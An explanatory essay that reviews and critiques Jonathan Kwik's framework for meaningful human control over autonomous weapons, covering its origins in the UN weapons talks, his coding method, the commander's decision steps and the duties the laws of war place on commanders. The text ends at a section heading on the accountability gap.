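# Jonathan Kwik's Framework for Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Weapons

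## What problem was Kwik trying to solve, and how?

An autonomous weapon system (AWS) is a weapon that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human action. Armed forces already have some. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that monitors and promotes the laws of war, named examples in a paper for UN talks (2016), including missile defences that shoot down incoming projectiles, loitering munitions that search a wide area for targets, and torpedoes that lie in wait underwater. A person decides to use the weapon, but its sensors and software determine which target it strikes and when. Meaningful human control (MHC) is the contested idea that people must keep substantive, not merely formal, control over such weapons and the force they apply. Jonathan Kwik, a legal scholar at the University of Amsterdam, merged nine years of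 competing proposals for MHC into one framework for military commanders in *A Practicable Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* (2022).

International humanitarian law (IHL) governs conduct in armed conflict. Its rule of distinction requires attackers to tell civilians and civilian objects from combatants and military objectives, and to attack only the latter. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the military advantage. The rule of precautions requires those who plan and carry out an attack to take feasible steps to spare civilians. All of these duties fall on people, who, according to the ICRC, cannot transfer them to a machine. With an autonomous weapon system (AWS), however, the commander has to judge the attack before launch, sometimes without knowing where or when the weapon will fire.

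### From a British policy paper to the UN talks

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from Article 36, a British NGO that works to limit the harm weapons cause. In March 2013 a defence minister told the House of Lords that weapon systems would always be under human control. Yet the Ministry of Defence's 2011 doctrine described letting an unmanned aircraft fire based on its own sensors as "only a small technical step", and said this could be legal. Article 36's *Killer Robots* (2013), published that April, pointed out that requiring "human control" alone excludes almost nothing, because a human always sets some parameters of the mission. The NGO wanted meaningful control over each individual attack, and it named three minimum requirements. The people responsible must have adequate information about the target area, the objectives and the weapon's effects. A human must start the attack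 by a positive action. Those who weigh the information and execute the attack must be accountable for the outcome.

States took up the idea quickly. They discuss autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty whose members decide by consensus, and held their first expert meeting in May 2014. According to *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2014), a paper from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), many delegations there welcomed MHC as a basis for discussion, while others wanted the concept developed further. In 2016, the ICRC described human control as "the overarching issue" in the debate. In 2019, the CCW states endorsed a guiding principle that "a range of factors" should determine the quality and extent of human-machine interaction, but they did not specify what would be sufficient.

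Some of this looseness was intentional. In *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Weapons* (2016), Heather Roff and Richard Moyes, then managing partner of Article 36, started from two premises: that a machine applying force with no human control is broadly unacceptable, and that a person who presses a "fire" button whenever a computer prompts them, without understanding the situation, is not substantively in control. They left the rest open, calling MHC "a space for discussion and negotiation", and explained that they used the word "meaningful" mainly to signal that the concept still needed a collective definition. Daniele Amoroso and Guglielmo Tamburrini (2019) write that the formula's "constructive ambiguity" let delegates talk without first agreeing where automation ends and autonomy begins.

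Kwik thinks Article 36 intended this openness from the outset, which seems only partly right. In 2013 the NGO asked for a "robust definition" and wanted it at the centre of efforts to prohibit fully autonomous weapons. It seems to have gradually adopted deliberate vagueness as the talks went on.

In *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems* (2015), Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre warned that without a clear definition, the term could become "a pleasant-sounding catchphrase". Worse, it might appear to resolve the problem while each party meant something different by it, and states could then base flawed policy on it. They also found that people disagree about what meaningful human control is for. Some treat it as a principle for designing and using weapons so that existing law can be obeyed. Others want a new rule that would make a weapon illegal if it lacked meaningful control, even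 if it could satisfy every current law of war.

UNIDIR suggested that MHC might not need a precise definition, since IHL already relies on terms that no treaty defines, such as "unnecessary suffering". That is a fair point about drafting treaties, but it gives little help to a lawyer or to an officer deciding whether a particular launch would be under control. Kwik notes that Human Rights Watch and the ICRC had both asserted that human control promotes or ensures compliance with IHL, and he objects that such claims are "unfalsifiable in a legal sense" until someone spells out what the control consists of.

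### Two lists that nearly match

By then, many people had tried to spell out what meaningful human control requires. To show why these attempts had not produced a common position, Kwik compared five requirements from Article 36 with five from the ICRC. Moyes had presented the Article 36 list at an ICRC expert meeting in March 2016, and his text appears in the meeting report, *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2016). The comparison below groups the two lists by subject.

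| Subject | Article 36 | ICRC |
|---|---|---|
| The technology | Predictable, reliable and transparent (one item) | Predictability; reliability (two items) |
| Knowledge | Accurate information on the desired outcome, the technology and the context | Knowledge of how the weapon functions and of the context |
| Human action | Timely judgement and action; potential for timely intervention (two items) | Intervention in development, deployment and use (one item) |
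| Accountability | A framework of accountability | Accountability for use |

Article 36 and the ICRC both include accountability, predictability and reliability. Article 36 requires slightly more knowledge, since it includes the outcome the commander wants. Kwik observes that the ICRC has no counterpart to Article 36's transparency requirement. This difference is smaller than it looks, because Moyes describes a transparent technology as one whose practical users can understand how it works, and that is nearly a precondition for the knowledge the ICRC requires.

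Moyes and the ICRC use "human intervention" differently. Moyes meant that a human can halt a weapon that runs for a long time, because the information behind the original decision becomes outdated. The ICRC also includes development, so programming the weapon counts as human intervention. Two delegations could therefore both endorse "human intervention" while thinking of different people acting at different times.

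Neither the ICRC nor Moyes offered a finished set of requirements, although the comparison presents their lists that way. When the ICRC listed nearly the same five items in April 2016, it introduced them as considerations "that have been suggested" and as avenues for future work. Moyes wrote that all his elements add to the extent of control, and that someone would still have to decide what counts as sufficient for each.

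The two organisations' lists are hard to reconcile even though the organisations broadly agree, so reconciling dozens of lists would be hopeless. To show this, Kwik adds a third source, the legal scholar Thilo Marauhn, who in 2018 reduced meaningful human control to cognition (the decision-maker knows the consequences) and volition (human intent persists through supervision, programming or deployment). Kwik then looks for common themes instead of matching individual items, and finds four across the three sources: awareness, some human involvement in the weapon's life cycle, prediction, and accountability. He also notes that the themes depend on one another, since someone who understands a weapon and its surroundings can predict what it will do.

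Kwik builds this demonstration from commonalities. Marauhn does not cover accountability, and Kwik writes "let us ignore this for the moment". Both organisations list reliability, but it gets no theme of its own. It reappears in the finished framework as something a commander should know about the weapon, which shifts the demand from the people who build the weapon to the person who uses it.

### The hypotheses and the data

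Kwik generalises from this exercise to two hypotheses. The first is that the scattered accounts of MHC form a coherent picture of the same core elements if a reader abstracts far enough from their wording. The second is that each element depends on earlier ones in a chronological chain. He calls each element a "facet" and each causal link by which one facet makes another possible a "process".

Amanda Musco Eklund (2020) had already worked on the first task in *Meaningful Human Control of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a master's project written at the Swedish Defence Research Agency. She compared how states and civil society organisations defined MHC, choosing them to represent opponents of new regulation, supporters of some regulation and advocates of a ban. She identified key elements that recurred in their definitions and remarked in passing that predictability might be a "goal-element" that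 the others serve, since limiting the context, or understanding the weapon or its environment, makes the weapon more predictable. She did not develop this idea, but Kwik built his processes on it.

Kwik gathered official statements, reports and academic writing from 2013 to 2021 by NGOs, international organisations, states and individual authors. He included a text if it claimed, explicitly or implicitly, that some condition would contribute to meaningful human control, or was necessary for it, a precondition of it or a key element of it. Texts that used only "human control" or "control" also qualified if they were clearly part of the debate, and his sources include a 2017 US statement on "appropriate levels of human judgment". He accepted texts that argued for a single element as well as full lists, and gave every statement the same weight regardless of who made it.

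Next, Kwik sorted the statements into preliminary categories taken from Musco Eklund, who names seven elements. He kept six because he considers the seventh, ethics and human dignity, a reason for wanting control rather than a form of it. As he gathered more material, he merged some categories and split others until he had five facets.

| Musco Eklund's element | Where it went in Kwik's framework |
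|---|---|
| Understanding the weapon system | Awareness |
| Understanding the environment | Awareness |
| Context control | Context control |
| Human supervision and ability to intervene | Context control, as the disputed sub-facet "linked control" |
| Predictability and reliability | Predictability |
| Accountability | Accountability |
| Ethical considerations and human dignity | Left out |
| No counterpart | Weaponeering, the choice of weapon for a target |

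Fusing and dividing the six categories would not produce weaponeering, the last row, because none of them covers the decision whether to use the weapon at all. The literature, including Moyes, supports the facet, but Kwik does not explain at what point in the coding it appeared.

Kwik searched the same material separately for processes, which he identified by causal wording ("provides", "is a function of", "would require", "can be achieved by", "will affect", "is linked to"). Where he found such a phrase, he could draw an arrow from one facet to another. He then numbered the facets in the order they apply and found that the arrows ran forward in time, consistent with how militaries plan and carry out attacks.

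### How much the method can support

Kwik reports that his analysis found both hypotheses accurate. This is too strong for the claim that the proposals agree, because he doesn't say how many statements he coded, and no second coder checked his classifications. Readers can follow the citations in his commentary on each facet to confirm that it has supporters, but they can't tell how many proposals left it out.

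Another problem is that the inclusion test groups statements that something contributes to control with much stronger statements that control is impossible without it. Kwik nonetheless describes the facets as requirements that decision-makers "must implement" to attain MHC. The coding can show that people in the debate consider the facets relevant to control, which is useful, but it cannot show that the facets are necessary.

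Under Kwik's rule, a briefing paper by a small NGO counts as much as the position of the United States. This equal weighting is defensible if the aim is to map a discussion, but less so if the result is supposed to express what the international community has accepted. Musco Eklund ranked states' definitions above those of NGOs, reasoning that states' positions decide how international law develops.

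Kwik looked for agreement among his sources. He explains that this worked for most facets because sources that did not propose a facet generally did not object to it either, which means he treated silence as compatibility. The approach did not work for linked control, in which a human stays connected to the weapon and can intervene, because some authors flatly deny that the law requires it and others insist that it does. He kept it in the framework with a caveat. He also added the commander's assessment after an attack, relying on what he calls "logical inference" because the sources rarely mention it.

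In a note, Kwik cites a rival explanation for the deadlock, which the legal scholar Thompson Chengeta suggested in 2016. Chengeta's explanation is that the parties hold irreconcilable normative views and will therefore postpone agreement on the criteria indefinitely, deliberately or not. A method designed to find common ground can hardly test this, but Musco Eklund examined conflicting views in part of her study and found evidence for it. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of NGOs, holds that a weapon which selects and engages its own targets is outside meaningful control. The United States holds that humans can make the necessary legal judgements before they activate it. Even if both accepted that a commander must understand the weapon, they would still disagree about whether the commander may launch it. Musco Eklund concluded that MHC was not yet defined well enough to be the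 basis of any regulation.

Kwik could instead have derived the content of MHC from ethical and legal arguments, as Amoroso and Tamburrini (2021) do in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*. Their arguments draw on the IHL rules, the need to ascribe responsibility, and human dignity. Whether an obligation derived this way is justified depends on the argument for it, not on how many delegations have endorsed it. Kwik's reference list includes neither of their papers. It also lacks *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2020), a joint study by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) and the ICRC that proposed practical controls on the weapon's parameters, its environment and its supervision. Including these works probably would not have changed the five facets much, since they cover largely the same topics, but the omissions are odd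 in a synthesis of the field.

The hypothesis about dependence is stronger, because most of the links can be justified without counting how many authors assert them. For example, a commander who does not know how a weapon reacts to civilian vehicles cannot predict what it will do on a busy road. The wording search is weak evidence for the hypothesis, because a coder cannot tell from a phrase like "is linked to" which way the dependence runs, and Kwik gives no rule for deciding.

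## How does a commander control an autonomous weapon under the framework?

Kwik arranges the facets around the weapon and its environment, since every use of a weapon involves both. In the central diagram of *A Practicable Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*, arrows connect the two in both directions. What the weapon senses in its environment affects what it does, and its actions then change the environment, ideally, but not necessarily, in the way the commander wanted. Anyone controlling the weapon therefore has to understand the weapon, the environment, and how the weapon reacts to that environment.

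In the framework, controlling the weapon is the job of the Deployer, the person who makes the final decision to use it in a given attack. "Deployer" is Kwik's label, not a military rank, and usually means whoever has the authority to select and tune weapons for a mission. The diagram maps the Deployer's reasoning, so the Deployer does not appear in it. The Operator appears only to supervise the weapon after release and to intervene.

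Kwik defends this arrangement with official positions. NATO doctrine from 2019 makes the commander "ultimately responsible for accepting risk", and the United States told the UN talks in 2017 that the commander is accountable in all cases. These positions concern responsibility and don't show that the Deployer has the most control. A better argument is that the Deployer has already chosen the weapon, the area and the settings by the time an Operator looks at a screen, and some autonomous weapons have no Operator.

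The cycle has six steps: awareness, weaponeering (the choice of weapon), context control, prediction, accountability and assessment. The Deployer can leave the cycle after the second step by rejecting the weapon, and accountability applies only if there is a violation. After assessment the cycle starts again, as military targeting does. Kwik covers only the operational phase, not the weapon's design or purchase. In *Lawfully Using Autonomous Weapon Technologies* (2024), a Lieber Institute post summarising his book of the same name, he writes that control begins long before deployment, peaks when the commander decides whether and how to use the weapon, and continues after release.

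### What the commander has to know

Technical awareness is knowledge of the weapon's hardware (munitions, sensors, chassis, method of attack) and software (how it reaches decisions, which tasks it performs, how accurate it is). A commander who knows only the accuracy figure may trust the weapon in conditions where it fails. Kwik repeats a possibly apocryphal story about a neural network that appeared to be very good at telling friendly tanks from enemy ones, until someone noticed that it was sorting the pictures by whether the sky was overcast or sunny.

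Technical awareness depends partly on work done well before an attack. Developers have to make the weapon transparent to its users, which is difficult when its software uses machine learning to derive its own rules from examples. The armed forces then have to train the commander.

Contextual awareness is knowledge of the area, which armed forces already gather routinely through intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance. The information the commander most needs depends on the weapon. If the weapon cannot tell civilians from combatants, the commander most needs to know whether any civilians are present. Conditions change quickly, so the commander has to keep this information up to date until the decision to launch.

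Interaction awareness combines the two, since the commander has to know how this weapon will react to these surroundings. All weapons require some of it, and Kwik remarks that an artillery officer who cannot account for the wind is a bad commander. Autonomous weapons require much more. Officers learn from experience how wind moves a shell, but no amount of field experience would explain why a reflection from a stained-glass window makes an otherwise reliable weapon malfunction, an example given in the Lieber Institute post. In the earlier *Algorithmic fog of war*, Kwik and Van Engers (2021) point out that the software may also perform differently depending on how many people and machines are nearby, and whether they are hostile, friendly or indifferent.

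Kwik later proposes that developers, reviewers and commanders agree on an "intended operational environment", a short description of the conditions for which the weapon was built and tested. It might specify low- to medium-density suburbs and towns, in daytime, without extreme weather, against regular forces. The commander then checks whether the planned attack fits the description, which is much easier than trying to imagine every strange input.

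The environment also includes the enemy, who will try to degrade, deceive or take over the weapon. The rule of precautions requires attackers to consider foreseeable countermeasures that could affect civilians. Laugrand (2025), reviewing the book in *Jonathan Kwik, Lawfully Using Autonomous Weapon Technologies*, writes that Kwik distinguishes inputs that mislead the weapon in the field, poisoned training data, and backdoors, which combine the two. A commander can watch for misleading inputs, but poisoning happens during development, so the commander will know about it only if someone else has discovered it.

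Kwik also uses awareness to test whether human supervision is real. He takes from critics three reasons why a person with a veto over a weapon may have no good basis for using it, and so may not control the weapon. The supervisor may not understand the weapon, may trust it too much (automation bias), or may know too little about the situation to recognise a bad decision.

Kwik and Van Engers cite a Patriot air-defence system that shot down two friendly aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. One of the main causes was that too little effort had gone into finding the system's weaknesses during design, so its operators did not know about them and could not act to prevent the incident.

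Kwik says that awareness "remedies" these failures, which is plausible for ignorance but doubtful for automation bias. A supervisor may know that a weapon misidentifies one target in fifty and still approve the fiftieth without checking it, after forty-nine correct identifications.

### Refusing the weapon

The Deployer uses this information to decide whether to use the weapon at all. Kwik calls this step weaponeering, a term from US military vocabulary, and considers it the most powerful form of control a commander has over any weapon. The Deployer can reject an AWS because it could not comply with IHL in the circumstances or because it does not suit the mission. Adjusting the weapon's settings is separate and belongs to context control. The 2024 book makes this distinction clearer by calling the facet "weapon selection".

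Jeroen van den Boogaard and Mark Roorda, whom Kwik quotes, call the decision to use a weapon "the ultimate failsafe". They argue that a full capacity to decide may fully compensate for an inability to understand the weapon's possible effects. This seems right only if the commander treats that inability as a reason not to use the weapon. A commander who launches it anyway chooses freely but exercises hardly any control over what it does.

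Commanders can also more easily refuse to use an autonomous weapon when another weapon can do the job. Laugrand reports that Kwik argues in the book that other weapons offer many of the advantages people attribute to autonomous ones. If so, commanders would often lose little by refusing.

Kwik's claim that the facets "cannot be fulfilled out of sequence" is too strict. A commander may accept a weapon only because its area can be limited, and Kwik says the Deployer must reject a weapon at the second step if it lacks a setting that lawful use would require. The Deployer therefore has to consider the limits and their likely effect before choosing the weapon. The numbering better describes the order in which a commander settles each matter than the order in which they think about it.

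### Limiting what the weapon can do

Once the Deployer has accepted the weapon, context control restricts how it operates. System control means changing the weapon's settings. The Deployer can limit its tasks, types of target and methods of attack, or forbid some of its munitions. They can also switch off its ability to learn in the field, which may improve its performance but makes it less predictable. Some authors have proposed standing orders, such as an absolute ban on a particular action, or a "shoot last" rule under which the weapon holds fire until someone fires at it. All of these options depend on which settings the developers provided.

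Operational control limits the mission. The Deployer can keep the weapon stationary or confine it to set coordinates, and limit how long it stays active. They can also change the surroundings, for example by setting up a perimeter or closing a section of airspace to civilian aircraft.

On time limits, Kwik writes that the probability of failures or unintended consequences increases "proportionally" with the weapon's active time. A simple calculation shows how far this holds. The numbers are purely illustrative. Suppose a weapon has a constant 1% chance of making an error in each hour, whatever happened in the hours before. Its chance of getting through one hour without an error is 0.99, and its chance of getting through n hours is 0.99 multiplied by itself n times. The chance of at least one error is therefore:

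1 − (0.99)^n

| Active time | Chance of at least one error | If the chance grew in proportion |
|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | about 2% | 2% |
| 10 hours | about 10% | 10% |
| 100 hours | about 63% | 100% |

Kwik's statement is a good approximation for short missions and an overestimate for long ones. It is exact for the expected number of errors, which rises steadily and reaches one after 100 hours.

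The assumption of a constant hourly risk matters more than the shape of this curve. Kwik cites Rebecca Crootof's argument that a longer active time gives unforeseen factors more opportunity to enter the environment, and he notes that an area may be free of civilians only for a certain period. Both points suggest that later hours are more dangerous than early ones. If the hourly risk rose from 1% in the first hour to 2% in the second and so on up to 10% in the tenth, the chance of at least one error in ten hours would be about 43% instead of 10%. Total risk would then grow much faster than active time, and a commander setting a time limit should mainly consider how long the information on which the launch was based will stay valid.

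Linked control, the disputed sub-facet, relies on a two-way connection. The weapon sends data that lets the Operator supervise it, and the Operator can send back instructions to redirect it or abort the attack. The Operator supervises mainly to be able to intervene, since nobody can correct a weapon without knowing what it is doing. The Operator also needs a usable interface and enough time to decide.

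Linked control is often unavailable in the situations where autonomous weapons are most attractive. Two of the main military reasons for automation that Kwik and Van Engers list are speed beyond human reactions, as in missile defence, and the ability to keep working when the connection fails underwater, underground or under jamming. In those situations, commanders have to rely on refusal and on limits set before launch.

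### Prediction, accountability and assessment

Kwik lists predictability and accountability as facets but treats both as results of the others, following Musco Eklund's remark about "goal-elements". A commander can't make an attack more predictable directly, but can learn more about it or allow the weapon to do less. Awareness improves the commander's forecast of what a given weapon will do in a given place, while context control reduces the number of things that could happen. A commander needs both because predictability, in Richard Moyes's view, is a feature of the interaction between weapon and environment. The same weapon may be predictable over open desert and unpredictable over a city.

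Accountability comes after the earlier steps because Kwik wants it to be just, and the Deployer can be justly blamed only if those steps gave them knowledge and a real choice.

In a report the journal published alongside *A Practicable Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*, a referee singled out this treatment of the two as an important proposition. But it makes the list of facets misleading, because Kwik defines facets as requirements that decision-makers must implement, and nobody can implement a result. Laugrand calls all five elements "leviers" (levers), but a commander can use only the first three that way.

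The final step is assessment after the attack. It is logically part of awareness, and Kwik places it last only because of when it happens. He inferred the need for it from military targeting, which depends on feedback, as any good decision-making process does. Commanders check whether they achieved their objective and what went wrong, and use the answers to plan the next attack.

Feedback is especially valuable for software because a flaw in a program is present in every copy. Kwik and Van Engers argue that when a malfunction occurs, the correction should reach all the systems that use the algorithm. They add that this is difficult because the cause of a failure can't be identified if nobody can interpret the software, and because some weapons destroy themselves when they hit the target.

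### One attack from start to finish

Laugrand recounts an example from the 2024 book that shows how the steps fit together. In it, an autonomous weapon cannot distinguish trams from tanks, so the commander confines it to an area without trams. To complete the example, suppose the weapon is a loitering munition and the commander wants to stop a column of tanks approaching a city.

The commander learns from test reports that the weapon confuses trams with tanks. Maps and recent surveillance show that the tram lines end at the ring road, and that the column is still in the farmland beyond it. The commander also asks how the weapon would react to other large vehicles, and what the enemy would do if it discovered the weapon's weakness. An obvious response would be to drive the tanks along the tram lines.

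If the column had already reached the city centre, the commander should reject the weapon and find another, or not attack. While the column is in the farmland, the commander can accept the weapon with limits. Instructing it to attack only tanks would not protect the trams, because it mistakes trams for tanks. System control doesn't help when a setting relies on the same faulty target recognition. The commander therefore uses operational control, entering coordinates that keep the munition well outside the ring road and a flight time short enough for the surveillance to remain current. If a link is available, an Operator watches the camera feed and aborts the attack if the munition selects something that isn't a tank.

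The commander can now predict that the munition will not hit a tram as long as it stays inside the area, but not that it will hit only tanks, since it might still mistake a combine harvester for one. If it did, any inquiry into accountability would start with what the commander knew and which limits they set. The commander would also learn from the assessment that the fault is wider than the test reports indicated, and everyone else using the same software would need to know about it.

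### Can tighter limits replace understanding?

Kwik claims that commanders can compensate for deficiencies in awareness "by greatly intensifying" context control. He supports this with a passage from Roorda, who suggested in 2015 that a commander who had great difficulty understanding a weapon would be more inclined to restrict its use. This plausibly describes how a careful officer behaves, but it does not show that the restrictions would be enough to compensate for the lack of awareness.

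The tram example doesn't show it either. The weapon in that case is deficient, but someone found the fault, so the commander understood the weapon well and chose the area accordingly. A commander who knew only that the software was hard to understand would have had no reason to avoid trams in particular.

Kwik and Van Engers had already considered the harder case of opaque software, whose users can see the inputs and outputs but not how one leads to the other. They conclude that a state arguably cannot use a fully opaque weapon and comply fully with IHL. One of their reasons is that a commander who does not understand how the surroundings affect the weapon can take "only so many effective precautions". *A Practicable Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* states this argument more strongly than the original, citing it to show that insufficient technical awareness would "in itself"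 preclude lawful use. Later in the article, Kwik says such deficiencies can be compensated for, but he does not reconcile the two statements. The referee who praised the article also thought he possibly underestimates the "black box" aspect of AI.

The statements are compatible if opacity is a matter of degree, as Kwik and Van Engers say it is. People can learn nothing about how some models work, but can at least roughly rank the factors that matter in others. The commander needs a reasonable understanding of how the weapon will behave in the situation, but Kwik and Van Engers do not expect a commander to audit software before an attack. Reviewers who have tested the weapon can approve it with restrictions that the commander follows. Tighter limits can therefore make up for weaker understanding, as long as someone knew enough to choose the right limits. But there is a minimum level of understanding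 below which the commander should refuse the weapon, and neither work establishes where it lies.

The claim also needs narrowing, because Kwik applies it to awareness in general while Roorda was writing about technical awareness. Limits cannot make up for ignorance of the area, since a commander who does not know who is there cannot pick a safe place or time. If anything, a commander who understands the weapon poorly needs to know its surroundings better. Limits would work best in a stretch of sea that the commander knows is empty except for enemy warships, where even a bizarre error would be unlikely to harm a civilian. Even there, the weapon has to stay inside the boundary. A fixed mounting or a small fuel tank limits its reach whatever the software does, but if the weapon has to keep itself within a set of coordinates, the commander is again depending on software they do not understand.

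## What do the laws of war require of a commander who follows the framework?

A commander could follow every step of the framework and still break the law. *A Practicable Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* organises existing proposals about control but does not settle how much of each facet international humanitarian law requires. Kwik ends it with a list of unanswered questions: how much transparency states must design into their weapons, how much intelligence about the area a commander needs, which legal principles govern the choice of weapon, and what obstacles there are to basing criminal liability on awareness, context control and prediction. His 2024 book addresses these questions from the commander's perspective. It relies mainly on Articles 51 and 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty with detailed rules on protecting civilians during attacks.

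### From facets to legal duties

Laugrand reports that the book examines five targeting rules. The table pairs each rule with the difficulty it raises when a weapon picks its own target.

| Rule | Article | Difficulty with an autonomous weapon |
|---|---|---|
| No indiscriminate attacks | 51 | The commander must direct the weapon at military objectives without choosing the individual target |
| No disproportionate attacks | 51 and 57 | The commander weighs civilian harm before knowing where the weapon will strike |
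| Minimise civilian harm | 57 | Most precautions have to be in place before launch |
| Warn civilians, if circumstances permit | 57 | The warning has to cover a whole area and period |
| Cancel or suspend an attack that turns out to be unlawful | 57 | Nobody may be watching, or able to recall the weapon |

One of the book's flowcharts takes commanders and their legal advisers through the two articles before an attack. According to Kwik's Lieber Institute post, the flowchart quickly leads to "reject use" if the weapon is inappropriate.

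Some critics think no commander using autonomous weapons could satisfy the rule against indiscriminate attacks. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) summarises their objection that computers cannot exercise the judgement that distinction requires, and that some autonomous weapons are too unpredictable for general use. The ICRC partly agrees in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), which describes weapons as potentially indiscriminate by nature if they work in opaque ways, for example because machine learning changes their behaviour after activation.

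In Kwik's framework, a commander's legal obligations depend on where and how the commander uses the weapon. The commander can rely on the reviewers' legal assessment when using the weapon in the intended operational environment for which developers tested it. Nobody has shown that the weapon can distinguish a target from a civilian object outside that environment, and Laugrand reports that Kwik thinks using it there should in itself count as an indiscriminate attack.

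A presumption of a violation would be easier to defend than an automatic violation. A weapon tested only in daylight does not become indiscriminate when used at dusk over an empty sea, though the commander should need good evidence before relying on that. Laugrand gives a second ground for a violation, which is using the weapon without a human operator first validating the targets. Requiring validation of every individual target would outlaw nearly all the weapons the book covers, so Kwik probably means something looser, such as approving the types of target.

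The book's legal test depends on the weapon (its ability to distinguish targets, its opacity), the surroundings (civilian density, weather) and the mission (time, area, types of target). Laugrand notes that Kwik insists on reading error rates in context. As an invented example, suppose a weapon attacks 95% of the tanks it encounters and mistakes 1% of civilian vehicles for tanks. In farmland with 20 tanks and 10 civilian vehicles, it would on average attack 19 tanks and 0.1 civilian vehicles. On a motorway with 20 tanks and 2,000 civilian vehicles, it would on average attack 19 tanks and 20 civilian vehicles, so more than half of its attacks would be on civilian vehicles even though its error rates are the same.

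In the 2022 article, context control was something a commander could do to gain control. In the book, according to Laugrand, Kwik regards all the context controls he identifies as obligations under the rule of precautions. Article 57, however, requires only feasible precautions. A shorter flight time may be little burden on the commander, but a perimeter takes troops who may be needed elsewhere. The obligation is best read as requiring the commander to apply every control that would reduce the danger to civilians and is practicable in the circumstances.

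The ICRC reaches a similar conclusion through different reasoning. It says the commander must make sure in advance that every possible strike would be lawful, throughout the area and for as long as the weapon is active, allowing for reasonably foreseeable changes. The commander can do this only under strict constraints, because otherwise there are too many outcomes to assess.

The ICRC's insistence on assessing every strike matters because, in law, an "attack" can also mean a larger concerted effort. Nathan Wood (2026), of Hamburg University of Technology, points this out in *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems* and refers readers to Kwik's work on the subject. If twenty strikes by a swarm form one attack, a commander might make a single proportionality judgement for all of them. The commander could then accept a strike with excessive civilian harm because the attack as a whole was proportionate.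 The ICRC's approach rules this out by requiring each strike to be assessed separately.

### What the state owes the commander

Kwik does not expect commanders to meet all these demands alone. He writes in his Lieber Institute post that a weapon's reliability, understandability and quality of testing are "faits accomplis" by the time it reaches them. The state must clearly define the weapon's intended operational environment and provide accuracy figures and training. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I also obliges states to determine whether a new weapon would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. The commander must use this information properly when choosing the weapon and setting its limits.

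This division is fair to commanders, but it works only if the state reliably describes the environment the weapon is meant for. Kwik takes no position on whether the weapon went through extensive review or "was hastily smuggled across the border". A smuggled weapon probably comes without such a description. The commander would then have no tested conditions to stay within, and by Kwik's reasoning should usually refuse it. A wrong description is harder to deal with, because a commander who relies on it may do everything the law expects and still kill civilians. This could happen if the state certifies a weapon for towns where it malfunctions.

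### Must someone be able to intervene?

Article 57 requires attackers to cancel or suspend an attack if "it becomes apparent" that the target is not a military objective or that civilian harm would be excessive. Laugrand reports that the book applies this duty to the Deployer. But the treaty does not specify to whom the problem must become apparent. If nobody is watching the weapon, the problem may not become apparent to anyone until after the attack. The dispute over linked control, the live connection to an Operator, is mainly about whether the law allows a commander to launch in that situation.

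Kwik quotes Thompson Chengeta's view that "humans must participate in decision-making in real time". One reason is that circumstances change after launch. The ICRC observes that a person's legal protection can change rapidly before a strike, for example when a soldier surrenders. An Operator could notice the surrender and abort the strike, but a time limit or a boundary would not protect that soldier.

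Kwik also cites a 2019 ICRC statement for the view that linked control is necessary. The ICRC's 2026 paper is less clear about existing law. It recommends a new treaty that would require effective human supervision, timely intervention and deactivation. But it also recommends a ban on unpredictable weapons, some of which the ICRC thinks current law may already prohibit, so the proposed supervision requirement does not settle whether launching without a link is unlawful today.

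Jeroen van den Boogaard and Mark Roorda deny that the law strictly requires a link to the weapon after deployment. They distinguish "positive control", meaning the ability to abort or redirect a deployed weapon, from "procedural control", meaning limits on its settings and mission. They see the decision to use the weapon as the ultimate failsafe, so in their view a commander who makes that decision well can be in control without being able to intervene later.

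Wood defends this position for "off-the-loop" weapons, which nobody can guide or override after launch. He argues that requiring direct human control over each attack is a "ban in disguise". It would rule out existing missile defences. It would also cast doubt on ordinary weapons, such as fire-and-forget missiles and munitions that scatter over an area, because nobody can foresee the exact conditions in which they will strike.

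Wood argues that limits set beforehand can serve the same purpose as supervision. Some limits are physical. A weapon carrying one grenade cannot bring down a multi-storey building, and one with a range of five miles cannot attack a city fifty miles away. Others concern the mission. Wood describes an anti-tank weapon that uses radar, sound and ground vibrations, and can tell tanks from cars but not from heavy farm machinery. The commander can keep it away from farm machinery, as in Kwik's tram example, or use it at night, when farmers are unlikely to be working but enemy tanks may still be in the field. Borrowing a distinction from Sean Welsh, Wood concludes that humans need to control the "policy loop", in which they set the rules, but not necessarily the "firing loop", in which the weapon executes them.

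Wood says that in current practice, anti-missile systems and active protection systems, which shoot down projectiles aimed at a vehicle, often do not require a human supervisor. But the ICRC says that almost all autonomous weapons are supervised in real time by a human operator who can intervene, and it includes such systems among its examples. Both could be right if an operator can switch the system off but has no time to judge each shot. Current practice would then support a duty to keep a way to switch the system off more strongly than a duty to approve every strike.

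Wood's argument also depends on a minimal idea of control. He says that a person who fires blindly into the air has meaningful control over the gun but uses it with criminal negligence. In Kwik's framework, that person fails the first step, awareness. If a person can have control and still be grossly negligent, showing that an off-the-loop weapon is under control does not show that its use is lawful. Wood assumes that commanders act in good faith and that the weapon does not learn in the field, so his conclusion covers careful use of fairly stable weapons.

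The better reading of Article 57 seems to lie between the two positions. An artillery crew cannot recall a shell, and nobody thinks this alone makes artillery unlawful, so the duty to cancel an attack can hardly mean that every weapon must be recallable. But the commander must take feasible precautions in choosing the means of attack. If a link to the weapon is available and would probably prevent civilian deaths, the commander needs a good military reason to give it up, such as an enemy who could trace the signal. Without a link, the commander has to foresee more, which usually means limiting the weapon to a smaller area and a shorter mission.

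Kwik did not try to settle the dispute in 2022. He thought both sides had many valid arguments and considered the legal question too complicated for the article. He also asked whether the supposed requirement rests on law at all or only on ethics. His account of the dispute is a little confusing because he cites the legal scholar Alan Schuller among both the opponents and the supporters of the requirement.

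### The accountability gap and Kwik's reply

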